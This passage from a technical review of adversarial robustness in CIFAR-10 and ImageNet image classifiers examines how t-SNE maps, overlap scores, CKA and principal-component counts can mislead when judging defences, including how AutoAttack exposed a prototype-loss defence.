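Another possible explanation is that t-SNE responds to relative distances. Suppose neighbouring clean vectors are 3 apart before the compactness terms are added, and an attack moves a vector by 2. The attacked version is then its clean twin's nearest neighbour, so clean and attacked points mix on the map. Now suppose the new terms bring neighbouring clean vectors to within 0.1 of each other and reduce the movement to 0.5, in roughly the same direction for every image. The twins are four times closer than before, but each clean vector now has many clean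 neighbours that are closer still. t-SNE may therefore draw clean and attacked images as separate groups even though the training worked as intended. One could check for this by measuring the average distance between twins in each network and dividing it by the spacing of that network's clean vectors.

Bui and colleagues added a third axis showing the entropy of the network's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. Successful attacks on their network mostly had high entropy, while those on the ordinary adversarially trained network showed no clear pattern. This difference is better evidence that attacks can be detected than the gaps on the map are.

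If the system has to classify every image, overlap is a good sign when the attacked images land among clean images of their *true* class. Overlap with another class means the attack worked. A strong attack on an undefended network can produce neat groups that coincide with clean ones, and only the true labels show that the images are in the wrong places. A single robustness score based on overlap therefore needs to distinguish between the two cases.

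Separation is useful if the system can refuse to answer or pass an image to a person. Suppose it receives 1,000 attacked images and would classify 600 correctly. A detector that rejects them all prevents 400 mistakes but also discards 600 correct answers. This may be worthwhile for reading cheques, where a clerk can read the rejected ones, but not for sorting holiday photographs. The separation of Bui and colleagues' unsuccessful attacks is less obviously good, because rejecting those images would discard correct answers.

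Separation also has to hold against an attacker who knows about the detector. The attacks shown in Bui and colleagues' maps were designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that fool the classifier while keeping the latent vector close to clean ones and the entropy low.

Mao and colleagues avoid most of the conflict by having two goals. They want attacked images to mix with images of their true class, and any that still fool the network to stay at the edge of the wrong class, where a detector might catch them. To check this on a map, a researcher would need to mark successful and unsuccessful attacks differently and show each image's true class.

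### A well-separated plot and a broken defence

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, built a defence around the idea that adversarial examples exist because different classes lie too close together in latent space. They gave each class a *prototype*, a point in latent space that the network learns during training. For an image with latent vector f and true class y, they added this loss to the usual one:

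‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ y} (‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖)

Here w_j is the prototype of class j and k is the number of classes. The loss falls when an image moves closer to its own class's prototype or further from the others, or when the prototypes move apart. Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at several layers of a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10.

Their paper opens with a figure of "2D penultimate layer activations" for clean and PGD-attacked images. In it, the attacked image falls in the wrong class after ordinary training, but stays in its own class after training with the prototype loss, where the classes are well separated.

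Mustafa and colleagues don't explain in the paper how they made this figure. The penultimate layers of their networks have 64 numbers for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10, so they must have reduced these to two. They may have used t-SNE or PCA, or trained a special network with only two numbers in that layer. If they used t-SNE, the wide gaps could be misleading for the reasons given earlier. A special network would give exact distances, but it would be a different network from the one in the results. A longer version of the paper, *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2020), has the same figure and caption.

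The figure shows that one attack failed on a network with more widely spaced classes. On the web page for their code, Mustafa and colleagues say it shows that the closeness of features is the main reason adversarial examples exist. A plot of two networks can't establish this, because the attack may have failed for another reason.

Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with the prototype loss alone, and 46.7% when they added adversarial training. The attack had a perturbation budget of 0.03, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

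They also checked for *gradient masking*, in which a network seems robust only because its gradients give the attacker no useful direction. Their network showed none of the common signs: one-step attacks working better than multi-step ones, attacks without access to the network working better than attacks with full access, or accuracy staying high however large the budget.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then tested it with *AutoAttack*. This runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

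- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, then halves them and returns to the best point so far when progress slows.
- Auto-PGD with another loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs only the network's outputs.

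The first three attacks each take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. The settings are the same for every network, so researchers don't have to tune the attack to each defence.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy, budget 8/255 | Mustafa and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.16% | 86.21% | 87.14% |
| Robust accuracy listed as originally reported | 32.32% | 50.03% | 47.04% |
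| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 8.16% | 49.65% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, other loss | 1.13% | 47.44% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 0.71% | 47.91% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% | 56.98% | 53.10% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 0.28% | 47.41% | 44.04% |

Under AutoAttack, Mustafa and colleagues' network classified only 28 of 10,000 test images correctly. The originally reported figure of 32.32% matches neither result in their paper. Their code page lists a network without adversarial training that scores 89.55% on clean images and 31.10% under PGD, close to the network in the table. Croce and Hein therefore probably tested a version without adversarial training, so it would be unfair to say that AutoAttack reduced the claimed 46.7% to 0.28%.

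Mao and colleagues' defence held up much better. In their own tests, it beat an adversarially trained network by 4.8 percentage points under the strongest PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, it beat Mądry and colleagues' network by 3.4 points. This was probably the same comparison network, since the clean accuracies match. Both defences separate classes in latent space, and both papers included plots in which attacked images stayed away from the wrong class. The important difference may be that Mao and colleagues trained on PGD attacks throughout.

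Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally claimed. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. Hou and colleagues' network is not in the main results. Its reported accuracy under PGD is 71.6%. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's table reached only 59.5% under AutoAttack at almost the same budget, even with extra training data.

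Another reason to be cautious about Hou and colleagues' figure is that their PGD attack seems to have been weaker than it should have been. They report that ordinary adversarial training gave 49.0% accuracy under PGD but only 33.2% under BIM, even though the two attacks are nearly the same.

### Why the original attack failed

Mustafa and colleagues used a PGD attack with ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. This limits the search, because a pixel that starts at its clean value reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Auto-PGD with the same kind of loss took 100 steps, chose their sizes automatically and reduced accuracy to 8%, so better optimisation probably explains most of the drop.

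The cross-entropy loss also caused problems for PGD. It depends on the probability p that the network assigns to the correct class, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. If the network's three highest outputs are 12, 10 and 4, and the correct class has the 12, then p is about 0.88 and 1 − p is 0.12. Multiplying all the outputs by ten doesn't change the network's answer for any image, but it reduces 1 − p to about 0.000000002. When the outputs are large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no gradient to follow.

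Croce and Hein's alternative loss avoids this by using a ratio. It divides the correct class's lead over its closest rival by the difference between the highest and third-highest outputs, then reverses the sign so that the attack can maximise the result. In the example, the ratio is (12 − 10) / (12 − 4) = 0.25, and it stays 0.25 when the outputs grow tenfold.

A t-SNE map can't reveal this problem. Multiplying a network's latent vectors and its final layer's biases by ten makes every output ten times larger. The predictions stay the same, and so does the map of the clean images, because t-SNE adjusts its kernel widths to the overall scale. A network on which PGD fails for lack of a gradient can therefore have the same clean map as one on which PGD works.

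### The gap and the movement

Whether an attack can succeed depends on the gap between classes relative to how far it can move a latent vector. Suppose two networks each have a boundary halfway between their two closest clean vectors of different classes:

| | Gap between classes | Distance to the boundary | Worst movement towards the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 10 | 5 | 6 | The attack succeeds |
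| Network B | 4 | 2 | 1 | The attack fails |

Network A has a wider gap, but Network B is more robust. Mustafa and colleagues state the same rule as a proposition. If no change within the budget moves a vector by more than λ, a gap greater than 2λ guarantees robustness. Network B meets this condition, with a gap of 4 and a 2λ of 2, but Network A doesn't, with a gap of 10 and a 2λ of 12.

Their prototype loss rewards a wide gap but doesn't limit λ. If an image is at distance 1 from its own prototype and 10 from every other, and the prototypes are 10 apart, the loss is 1 − (10 + 10) = −19. Multiplying every distance by ten lowers the loss to −190, but λ also becomes ten times larger and the network is no more robust. Training may not scale the distances exactly this way, but a lower loss need not mean a better defence. Adversarial training addresses the movement more directly.

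A map of clean images contains no information about λ, and a map that includes attacked images shows only the movements that one attack found. If a weak attack moved the vectors in Network A by 3, the map might show every attacked image inside its class, even though a better attack could move them by 6 and cross the boundary. This problem is separate from the false clusters that t-SNE can create, because even an exact picture of the latent vectors would be incomplete if the researcher had run a weak attack.

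More attacks can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy, so they never prove that the remaining images are safe. For some networks, a mathematical proof can provide a lower bound. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers had proved that no attack within the budget could bring it below 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.64 percentage points.

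### How researchers evaluate defences now

Researchers still design defences by arranging classes in latent space. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) combines adversarial training with losses that pull each image towards its own class's prototype and push it away from the other prototypes. It reports better clean accuracy than competing methods but only "competitive" robustness. Researchers also still use maps to judge such arrangements, as in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026).

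Tests of robust accuracy have become more standardised. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it is now the usual benchmark for image classifiers when attacks have a fixed limit on how much they can change the pixels. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank networks on CIFAR-10 and other datasets.

Researchers need to add *adaptive attacks*, which target the particular defence, whenever a defence has parts that AutoAttack ignores. If a network makes random choices, an attacker needs to average the gradient over several runs. Croce and Hein averaged over 20 runs per step and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all nine results they checked for randomised defences. If a defence includes a detector, the attack has to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

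These attacks can also improve the maps. A researcher can plot the most damaging version of each image that any attack found, rather than the result of a single PGD run, and mark whether it fooled the network. A map of Mustafa and colleagues' network made this way would show all but 28 of the 10,000 test images as failures.

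## A robustness score computed from the map

Readers had to judge the maps in the previous section by eye, which is laborious when a network has dozens of layers, each needing its own map. Valentim and colleagues replaced this judgement with a score, the share of images whose clean and adversarial versions stay close together on a layer's t-SNE map. They computed the score for each layer to find where in a network an attack takes effect. Robust accuracy can't show this because it depends only on the network's final prediction.

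### The networks, attacks and maps

Valentim and colleagues studied two CIFAR-10 classifiers, both trained without any defence. WRN-28-10 is a hand-designed wide residual network with 28 convolutional layers. DENSER has ten convolutional layers and came from *neuroevolution*, a search that repeatedly mutates network designs and keeps the best. WRN-28-10 classified 94.8% of clean images correctly, and DENSER classified 93.7% correctly.

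The researchers drew ten random, class-balanced validation sets of 5,000 images each from the 10,000 test images. Any two sets share about half their images, and the networks stayed the same. The spread across the ten runs therefore shows how much the score depends on the choice of images, but not how much it would vary between separately trained copies of a network. That variation could matter, because Valentim and colleagues couldn't reproduce the results of the ready-made WRN-28-10 by retraining.

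They attacked only the images that a network classified correctly, using three versions of Auto-PGD with 100 steps each. One used the cross-entropy loss, another used Croce and Hein's ratio-based loss, and the third aimed the ratio-based loss at each of nine wrong classes in turn. Each attack ran under two separate limits on the change to an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The L∞ limit let each pixel value change by at most 8/255, the usual choice. The L2 limit capped the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes at 0.5. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in every case.

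For each layer, they fitted one t-SNE map to the clean and adversarial vectors together, using a perplexity of 50, 1,500 steps, PCA initialization and a Barnes-Hut θ of 0.5. The map for WRN-28-10 would have contained about 4,740 pairs, plus about 260 clean images that the network misclassified. Those images affected the layout but did not count as pairs.

### The overlap rule

For each clean image, Valentim and colleagues find the nearest clean image of another class on the map. If the adversarial version of the first image is closer to it than that, the pair *overlaps*:

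‖cᵢ − aᵢ‖ < min ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖, over all clean images j whose class differs from that of i

Here cᵢ and aᵢ are the map positions of the clean and adversarial versions of image i. The layer's score is the fraction of pairs that overlap. It is based on the idea that a robust layer should put both versions of an image at the same point on the map.

Suppose a map contains two cats and two dogs:

| Image | Clean position | Adversarial position | Distance between them | Distance to nearest clean image of the other class | Overlap? |
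|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Cat 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 5) | 5 | 4 | No |
| Dog 1 | (6, 0) | (6, 3) | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Dog 2 | (9, 4) | (2, 4) | 7 | 8.1 | Yes |

Three of the four pairs overlap, so the score is 0.75. The two cats move equally far but get different results because cat 2 is closer to a dog. Dog 2 counts as overlapping even though its adversarial version is nearer to both cats than to either dog. The rule measures how far the adversarial version moved but ignores the direction, so it can count a pair as robust when the attack has moved the image into another class.

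### Results by layer

The main results are for Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss:

| | L2 budget | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Near 1 in the first layers, almost 0 after the second of the four blocks in the last group | Falls earlier, almost 0 after the first block in the last group |
| DENSER | Near 1 until late in the network, with the largest drop at the last convolution | Drops at the fourth convolution, returns to nearly 1, then falls to 0 by the last convolution |

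The L∞ attack probably takes effect earlier because it allows larger changes to the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 attack's limit.

Under the L2 budget, WRN-28-10's score was below 0.4 from the 23rd of its 28 convolutions onwards, while DENSER's was below 0.4 only at the last of its ten. Valentim and colleagues take this as a sign that more of WRN-28-10's layers learn fragile representations. But both networks misclassified nearly every attacked image, so this difference barely affected accuracy.

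They also argue that the maps support the score. On DENSER's map just before the last convolution, few pairs fail the overlap test. On the next map, many pairs fail it, and the adversarial points encircle the clean ones. By the final layer, clean images are grouped by class, while adversarial images sit with other classes. This confirms that the formula captures what a viewer would notice. But because the score is computed from the same maps, the agreement isn't independent evidence about the latent vectors. The circle may also be partly an artefact, like the ring in Wattenberg and colleagues' tests.

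DENSER's recovery under the L∞ budget is the strangest result, and Valentim and colleagues don't explain it. It could be real, because many networks, including DENSER, contain ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with zero and can erase differences. If a clean vector is (−3, 2) and its adversarial version is (−1, 2.1), they are about 2 apart. After a ReLU they are (0, 2) and (0, 2.1), only 0.1 apart. But the dip could also come from the map. Classes tend to be mixed in early layers, so a clean image may have an image of another class very close by, and a slight change in the layout could make many pairs fail.

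Even if the recovery is real, the layer where it occurs hasn't undone the attack. DENSER's layers run in sequence, so the later layers get all their information about an image through that layer. The network still misclassifies nearly every adversarial image, so the clean and adversarial vectors at that layer must differ in a way that affects the classification. The same is true of the early layers with scores near 1. A high score means the difference is small compared with the distance between classes, but later layers can still amplify it.

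Valentim and colleagues suggest using the score to choose layers for attack detectors. A linear probe trained to tell clean from adversarial vectors would be a better guide, because it can detect a small but consistent difference that the overlap rule ignores.

### How class spacing changes the score

The threshold in the overlap rule comes from the map, so the score can change when the attack's effect does not. In the example with cats and dogs, move all the dog points, clean and adversarial, two units to the right. Every adversarial version is still exactly as far from its clean version as before, but the classes are further apart. Now move them two units to the left of their original positions instead:

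| Position of the dogs | Distances within pairs | Distances to the other class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units left | 5, 5, 3, 7 | 4, 2, 2, 6.4 | 0 |
| Original | 5, 5, 3, 7 | 6, 4, 4, 8.1 | 0.75 |
| Two units right | 5, 5, 3, 7 | 8, 6, 6, 9.8 | 1 |

A change in spacing alone can move the score from its lowest value to its highest, and t-SNE doesn't preserve the spacing between separate groups.

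Removing an image can also change the score. Without dog 1, cat 2's nearest dog is 8.1 away instead of 4, and all three remaining pairs overlap. Each threshold depends on a single closest image, so one dog placed among the cats can make several cats fail. Larger samples are more likely to include such a dog, so comparing scores from different numbers of images is risky.

t-SNE may also exaggerate a gradual change. If the two versions of an image stop being among each other's nearest neighbours from one layer to the next, t-SNE no longer pulls them together directly, and they can end up in different groups. A sharp drop in the score between two layers could therefore reflect a small change in the vectors.

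### The same rule in the original space

The rule could also be applied in the original space, without a map. It would then give the share of images that the attack moves less than the distance to the nearest clean image of another class. The spacing of the classes would still affect the result, but that spacing would come from the network rather than from t-SNE. Measuring movement against it is sensible because an attack's success depends on how far it moves a vector relative to the gap between classes.

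The result would also be easier to compare across layers and networks, because it would not depend on the scale of the distances. Multiplying all distances by ten or adding a constant to every squared distance would leave it unchanged, since the rule depends only on which of two distances is smaller. The impostor datasets that Bergam and colleagues built would therefore get the same score as the originals.

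A stricter test would fix the problem with dog 2 by requiring the adversarial vector to move less than *half* the distance to the nearest clean image of another class. The vector would then still be closer to its own clean version than to any clean image of another class. None of the four pairs in the example passes this test.

Neighbour counts by Ismalej and colleagues suggest how much flattening alone can separate adversarial points from their clean versions. For undefended networks under FGSM at 4/255, the clean version was among an adversarial point's ten nearest clean neighbours for 100% of images in the original space, but only 78% on the M-PHATE map. For networks trained and tested on the scaled-gradient attack at 16/255, the share fell from 100% to 84%. These neighbours were lost even though M-PHATE links the two versions of each image. t-SNE has no such link, so a low overlap score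 on a t-SNE map could also come partly from the flattening.

Measurements on a map can still rank networks correctly. When Ismalej and colleagues attacked all their networks with FGSM at 16/255, the networks with higher accuracy also had smaller movements on the map:

| Trained on | Accuracy under FGSM | Average movement on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 29.6% | 0.0082 |
| Scaled-gradient attack | 53.1% | 0.0060 |
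| L2 attack | 68.4% | 0.0051 |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 0.0044 |

The paper's main conclusion is that accuracy and geometry can rank defences in opposite orders. This happens when each network's accuracy is measured on the attack it was trained on. The network trained on the scaled-gradient attack then loses the least accuracy, mostly because that attack is so mild, even though its points move furthest on average across the three attacks. The disagreement is a good reason to test all networks on the same attack, but it's weaker evidence that geometry measures something accuracy doesn't.

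### Measuring similarity on the vectors themselves

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, also compared clean and adversarial images layer by layer, but without a map. They used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X be a table with one row for each clean image's latent vector, and Y the same for the adversarial versions. Subtract the average from each column, then compute

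CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent way to calculate it is to make a table of how similar each clean image is to every other clean image, make another for the adversarial images, and see how well the two tables line up. The result is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.

CKA therefore compares how the images are arranged relative to one another. *POUR* (2025) proves that rescaling or rotating all the vectors of one set leaves CKA unchanged. This lets researchers compare two networks whose latent vectors have different axes, which a joint map can't do. But it also means CKA doesn't measure how far an attack moves a vector.

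With only one number per image, CKA is the squared correlation between the clean and adversarial values. Take two cats with clean values of −1 and two dogs with clean values of 1:

| Effect of the attack | Adversarial values | CKA | Overlap score in the original space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves every image slightly towards the middle | −0.9, −0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds 10 to every image | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 1 | 0 |
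| Swaps the cats and the dogs | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps one cat and one dog | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If an attack turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, CKA would be perfect even though the network misclassified every image. Real attacks usually scatter a class's images over several wrong classes, which lowers CKA.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also reviews evidence that moving a subset of the points can change CKA a lot, and that someone can manipulate it without changing how the network behaves. CKA's standard formula also gives values close to 1, even for random data, when there are many more features than images. Cianfarani and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, fewer than the number of features in many layers, but with an estimator designed to remove this bias. The bias also wouldn't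 explain a difference between two networks of the same design, since their layers have the same number of features.

### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Cianfarani and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNets on two subsets of ImageNet. For each dataset, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training on 10-step PGD, then attacked the networks with 20-step PGD. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the ImageNet subsets.

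In the standard networks, CKA between clean and adversarial vectors was high in the early layers and fell to nearly zero by the end. On the ImageNet subsets, the attack had little effect on up to the first third of the layers. In the adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high until about the last ten layers, counting activation, pooling and normalisation layers separately. Networks trained against most other kinds of attack showed a similar pattern, but those trained against an attack that adds artificial snow did not.

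These measurements are much better evidence about adversarial training than a pair of maps, because they come from the vectors and include both kinds of network. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* also finds that adversarial training makes clean and adversarial representations more similar, and that greater similarity near the end of the network goes with greater robustness.

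An attack can still succeed when similarity is high. One of Cianfarani and colleagues' adversarially trained networks classified 87.6% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 44.2% under attack, so about half the images it could recognise were still vulnerable. A more robust network can also have lower similarity. When the researchers widened their adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy rose from 42.9% to 48.9%, but clean and adversarial vectors became less alike. The researchers suggest that a larger network has more capacity to represent the two differently.

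CKA also showed that the clean vectors of a standard network and an adversarially trained one have very little in common. Within an adversarially trained network, even distant layers resembled one another, whereas a standard network's layers were more specialised. The early layers settled within the first few passes through the training data, while the later ones kept changing after the network began to overfit.

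For standard networks, Valentim and colleagues' results broadly agree with those of Cianfarani and colleagues. Both studies tested undefended WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and found that clean and adversarial images begin close together and separate before the output. Cianfarani and colleagues didn't use a map, so t-SNE can't have created this trend. The two studies agree less on where the separation happens. Cianfarani and colleagues report differences in all but the first few layers of their standard networks, while the overlap score drops most steeply in the last group of blocks. Cianfarani and colleagues' results don't cover DENSER, so they can't show whether its recovery is real.

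The studies can't be compared on adversarial training, because Valentim and colleagues tested only undefended networks and left robust ones to future work. They also proposed using the overlap score to guide neuroevolution. But when Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) later searched for robust designs in *NERO-Net*, they instead combined clean accuracy with accuracy under FGSM.

Their results suggest that a score computed on undefended networks may not predict which design will benefit most from adversarial training. After ordinary training, their best design kept 47.9% of its correct answers under FGSM, against 39.7% for an earlier evolved network, though PGD reduced both to almost zero. After adversarial training, the earlier network did better under AutoAttack, keeping 47.1% against 40.4% for their design. Under an L2 budget, however, their design stayed ahead, with 71.0% against 60.8%.

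## Adversarially trained features that spread over more dimensions

Adversarial training may change how the latent vectors of clean images are arranged. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many principal components hold 95% of the variance in a ResNet-18's 512 latent features for CIFAR-10. The count was 12 after standard training and 143 after adversarial training with a budget of 8/255.

Ramesh and colleagues also used UMAP to map the 10,000 easiest and the 10,000 hardest images separately. They measured an image's difficulty by the average size of the loss gradient with respect to its pixels over the course of training. In the standard network, the easy images formed the core of each class, while the hard ones lay at the edges and mixed with other classes. In the adversarially trained network, the classes were again much less distinct on both maps. They conclude that this network's features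 are "not amenable to dimensionality reduction".

This is one of several possible reasons for a blurred map. The classes may really overlap in the original space, they may share features, or they may be separate in a way that two dimensions can't show.

### How the count works

To make the count, a researcher subtracts the average latent vector from every vector and runs PCA, which gives a variance λ for each of the 512 components, in descending order. The count is the smallest k for which

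(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ₅₁₂) ≥ 0.95

If a layer had only four components, with variances of 60, 25, 11 and 4, the running totals would be 60%, 85%, 96% and 100%, so the count would be 3. The count ignores class labels, so variance between classes and variance within them contribute in the same way.

The standard network's count of 12 is close to what *neural collapse* would produce. Many classifiers approach this state late in training, once they classify nearly all their training images correctly. The latent vectors of each class move closer to their average, and the class averages become equally distant from one another. The final layer's weights line up with these averages, so the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

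Ten equally spaced points span nine dimensions, just as three span a plane. In a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network, nine components would hold 11.1% of the variance each, and the count would be 9. A count of 143 therefore suggests that the adversarially trained network has collapsed less, with more variation within its classes.

It is hard to tell how much more. Suppose that nine components share the between-class variance equally, and that the within-class variance spreads evenly over the other 503:

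| Share of the variance within classes | Components needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 4% | 9 |
| 5.03% | 12 |
| 6.8% | 143 |
| 10% | 261 |

In this extreme case, a rise in the within-class share from about 5% to about 7% is enough to raise the count from 12 to 143. Real features don't spread so evenly, so the actual change was probably larger, but a count with a single cut-off can make a modest change look dramatic. Counts at several cut-offs would help, as would a plot of all 512 variances.

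The training settings may also explain part of the difference. Ramesh and colleagues list 300 passes through the data for standard training and 100 for adversarial training. They also list weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, as 2.5 times stronger for standard training. Longer training and stronger weight decay both tend to encourage collapse. The paper gives one count for each kind of training, with no spread over repeated runs. It also doesn't specify whether the images came from the training set or the test set, and collapse is usually stronger on training images.

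### Why extra dimensions can blur a map

In an isotropic Gaussian cloud, which has the same variance in every direction, the squared distance between two points is a sum of d independent terms, one for each dimension. The average of this sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only with √d. The distances therefore vary by about 1/√(2d) of their average, which is 20% for d = 12 and 6% for d = 143. This narrowing is called *distance concentration*. For a Gaussian cloud on a flat page, the variation is about 52%, so a map can't reproduce distances that are all nearly equal.

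Nearly equal distances don't hide classes by themselves, since t-SNE ignores any constant added to every squared distance. The difficulty is that the gap between classes has to stand out from the random variation in distance. Suppose each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres of two classes are 6 apart:

| | 12 dimensions | 143 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance within a class | 24 | 286 |
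| Average squared distance between the classes | 60 | 322 |
| Standard deviation of squared distances within a class | 9.8 | 33.8 |
| Difference between the averages, in standard deviations | 3.7 | 1.1 |

In 143 dimensions, many points in the other class are closer to a given point than many points in its own class, so nearest-neighbour lists start to mix classes, especially with ten classes rather than two. But a flat boundary halfway between the centres is three standard deviations from each centre in both cases, and misclassifies only about 0.1% of points. A linear probe could therefore separate the classes almost perfectly even if a t-SNE map showed them merging.

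Real latent vectors aren't isotropic, so 143 components may not behave like 143 equal dimensions. If one direction holds half the variance and 157 others share the rest equally, the count is again 143, but the distances between Gaussian points vary by about 30%, more than in the isotropic cloud with 12 dimensions. The *participation ratio*, (Σλ)² / Σλ², reflects this variation better than the count does. It equals d for an isotropic cloud and is about 4 in this example. A researcher can also measure the distances between latent vectors directly and report their standard deviation as a share of their average.

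### Maps of high-dimensional spheres

Li and Mossel examined an extreme case, with points scattered at random on a sphere in d dimensions. When every curve has the same fixed width, the best map squeezes nearly all the points into a tiny ball, because distance concentration makes their affinities nearly equal. Their theorem holds even when the number of points grows almost exponentially with d, so adding data doesn't easily prevent this.

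The theorem is less relevant to maps made with a normal perplexity. At perplexity 30, the search narrows each curve until small differences in distance affect the affinities, which are then no longer nearly equal.

Another of their results applies to every two-dimensional map, whatever the method. A grid of 33 rows and 33 columns divides a square map into 1,089 boxes. If the map has 10,000 points, at most 1,089 can be alone in a box, so at least 89% have another point within about 4% of the map's width. If the data are two-dimensional, these nearby points can be true neighbours. But random points on a high-dimensional sphere have no close neighbours, so most points on their map are near a point that was not close to them in the data.

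Li and Mossel also ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from each of several spheres, with a perplexity of 30, and coloured the points by their first coordinate:

| Dimensions | Map |
|---|---|
| 2 (a circle) | Neighbours stay together, but the loop has a break |
| 3 (an ordinary sphere) | Less clear, but nearby points are still mostly together |
| 5 | Points from distant regions mix, with some local structure left |
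| 20 | Worse than with 5 dimensions |
| 100,000 | Smaller in scale than with 20 dimensions |

The mixing is already visible at 5 dimensions, fewer than the nine that ten collapsed classes would span. However, the points on these spheres don't form groups. In another test, the researchers took a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1 and kept only points whose first coordinate was above 0.74 or below −0.74, which left two caps with a wide gap between them. t-SNE drew the caps as two separate clusters, but colouring the points by their second coordinate revealed no structure inside either one.

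Groups that are far apart can therefore stay separate on a t-SNE map even when the features spread over many dimensions, though the map may not show the structure inside each group. If extra dimensions do make an adversarially trained network's classes merge on a map, the gaps between the classes are probably modest compared with the variation within them.

### Overlapping classes and shared features

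Real overlap must explain some of the blur, because adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on clean images. Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on a random 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Their standard networks classified 93.3% of clean test images correctly, while those adversarially trained at 8/255 classified 78.1% correctly. The adversarially trained networks therefore placed more than a fifth of the test images on the wrong side of a decision boundary, and even a perfect map would show those images among other classes.

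Classes may also share features without overlapping, as cars and trucks both have wheels. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) called such shared features *cross-class features* and measured how much a network relies on them. For each attacked image, they multiplied each latent feature by the final layer's weight for the true class to get that feature's contribution to the correct answer. They averaged these contributions over each class, calculated the cosine similarity between every two classes, and added up the positive similarities to get a score. With ten classes and each pair counted in both directions, the highest possible score is 90.

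They trained a ResNet-18 variant adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data:

| Stage of training | Score for shared features | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust, pass 108 | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End, pass 200 | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The fall in robust accuracy after pass 108 is *robust overfitting*: the network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that the network first learns both class-specific features and features that classes share, such as wheels. It then relies less on wheels, they suggest, because a wheel in a car image also raises the network's output for trucks, which increases the training loss. Wheels would still have helped the network tell a new car from a frog.

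A simple model of three classes supports this. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two, and every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. In this model, adversarial training provably drops the shared features if the perturbation budget is above a certain threshold, even though keeping them would make the classifier more likely to answer correctly under attack.

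The same model shows why shared features could blur a map. If μ and σ are both 1, clean examples from two of the classes compare as follows:

| | Own features only | Own and shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance within a class | 2 | 6 |
| Average squared distance between classes | 4 | 10 |
| Ratio of between to within | 2 | 1.67 |
| Errors with a flat boundary halfway between the class centres | 16% | 8% |

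The shared features halve the errors because each class also lacks a feature that the other has. But these features add variation within each class, so distances distinguish the classes less clearly. A map based on distances could look worse even though the classes had become easier to separate.

Wei and colleagues also report lower scores for standard networks, which would fit with those networks' tidier maps. However, they scored the standard networks on clean images and the adversarially trained ones on attacked images, and the attack itself may change how similar the classes look. The comparison between pass 108 and pass 200 is fairer because both use attacked images and the same network.

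If shared features cause the blur, a map from pass 200 should look tidier than one from pass 108, even though the network is less robust at pass 200. Neural collapse would also make the later map tidier if it increased as training continued, so a tidier map wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How many components the classifier needs

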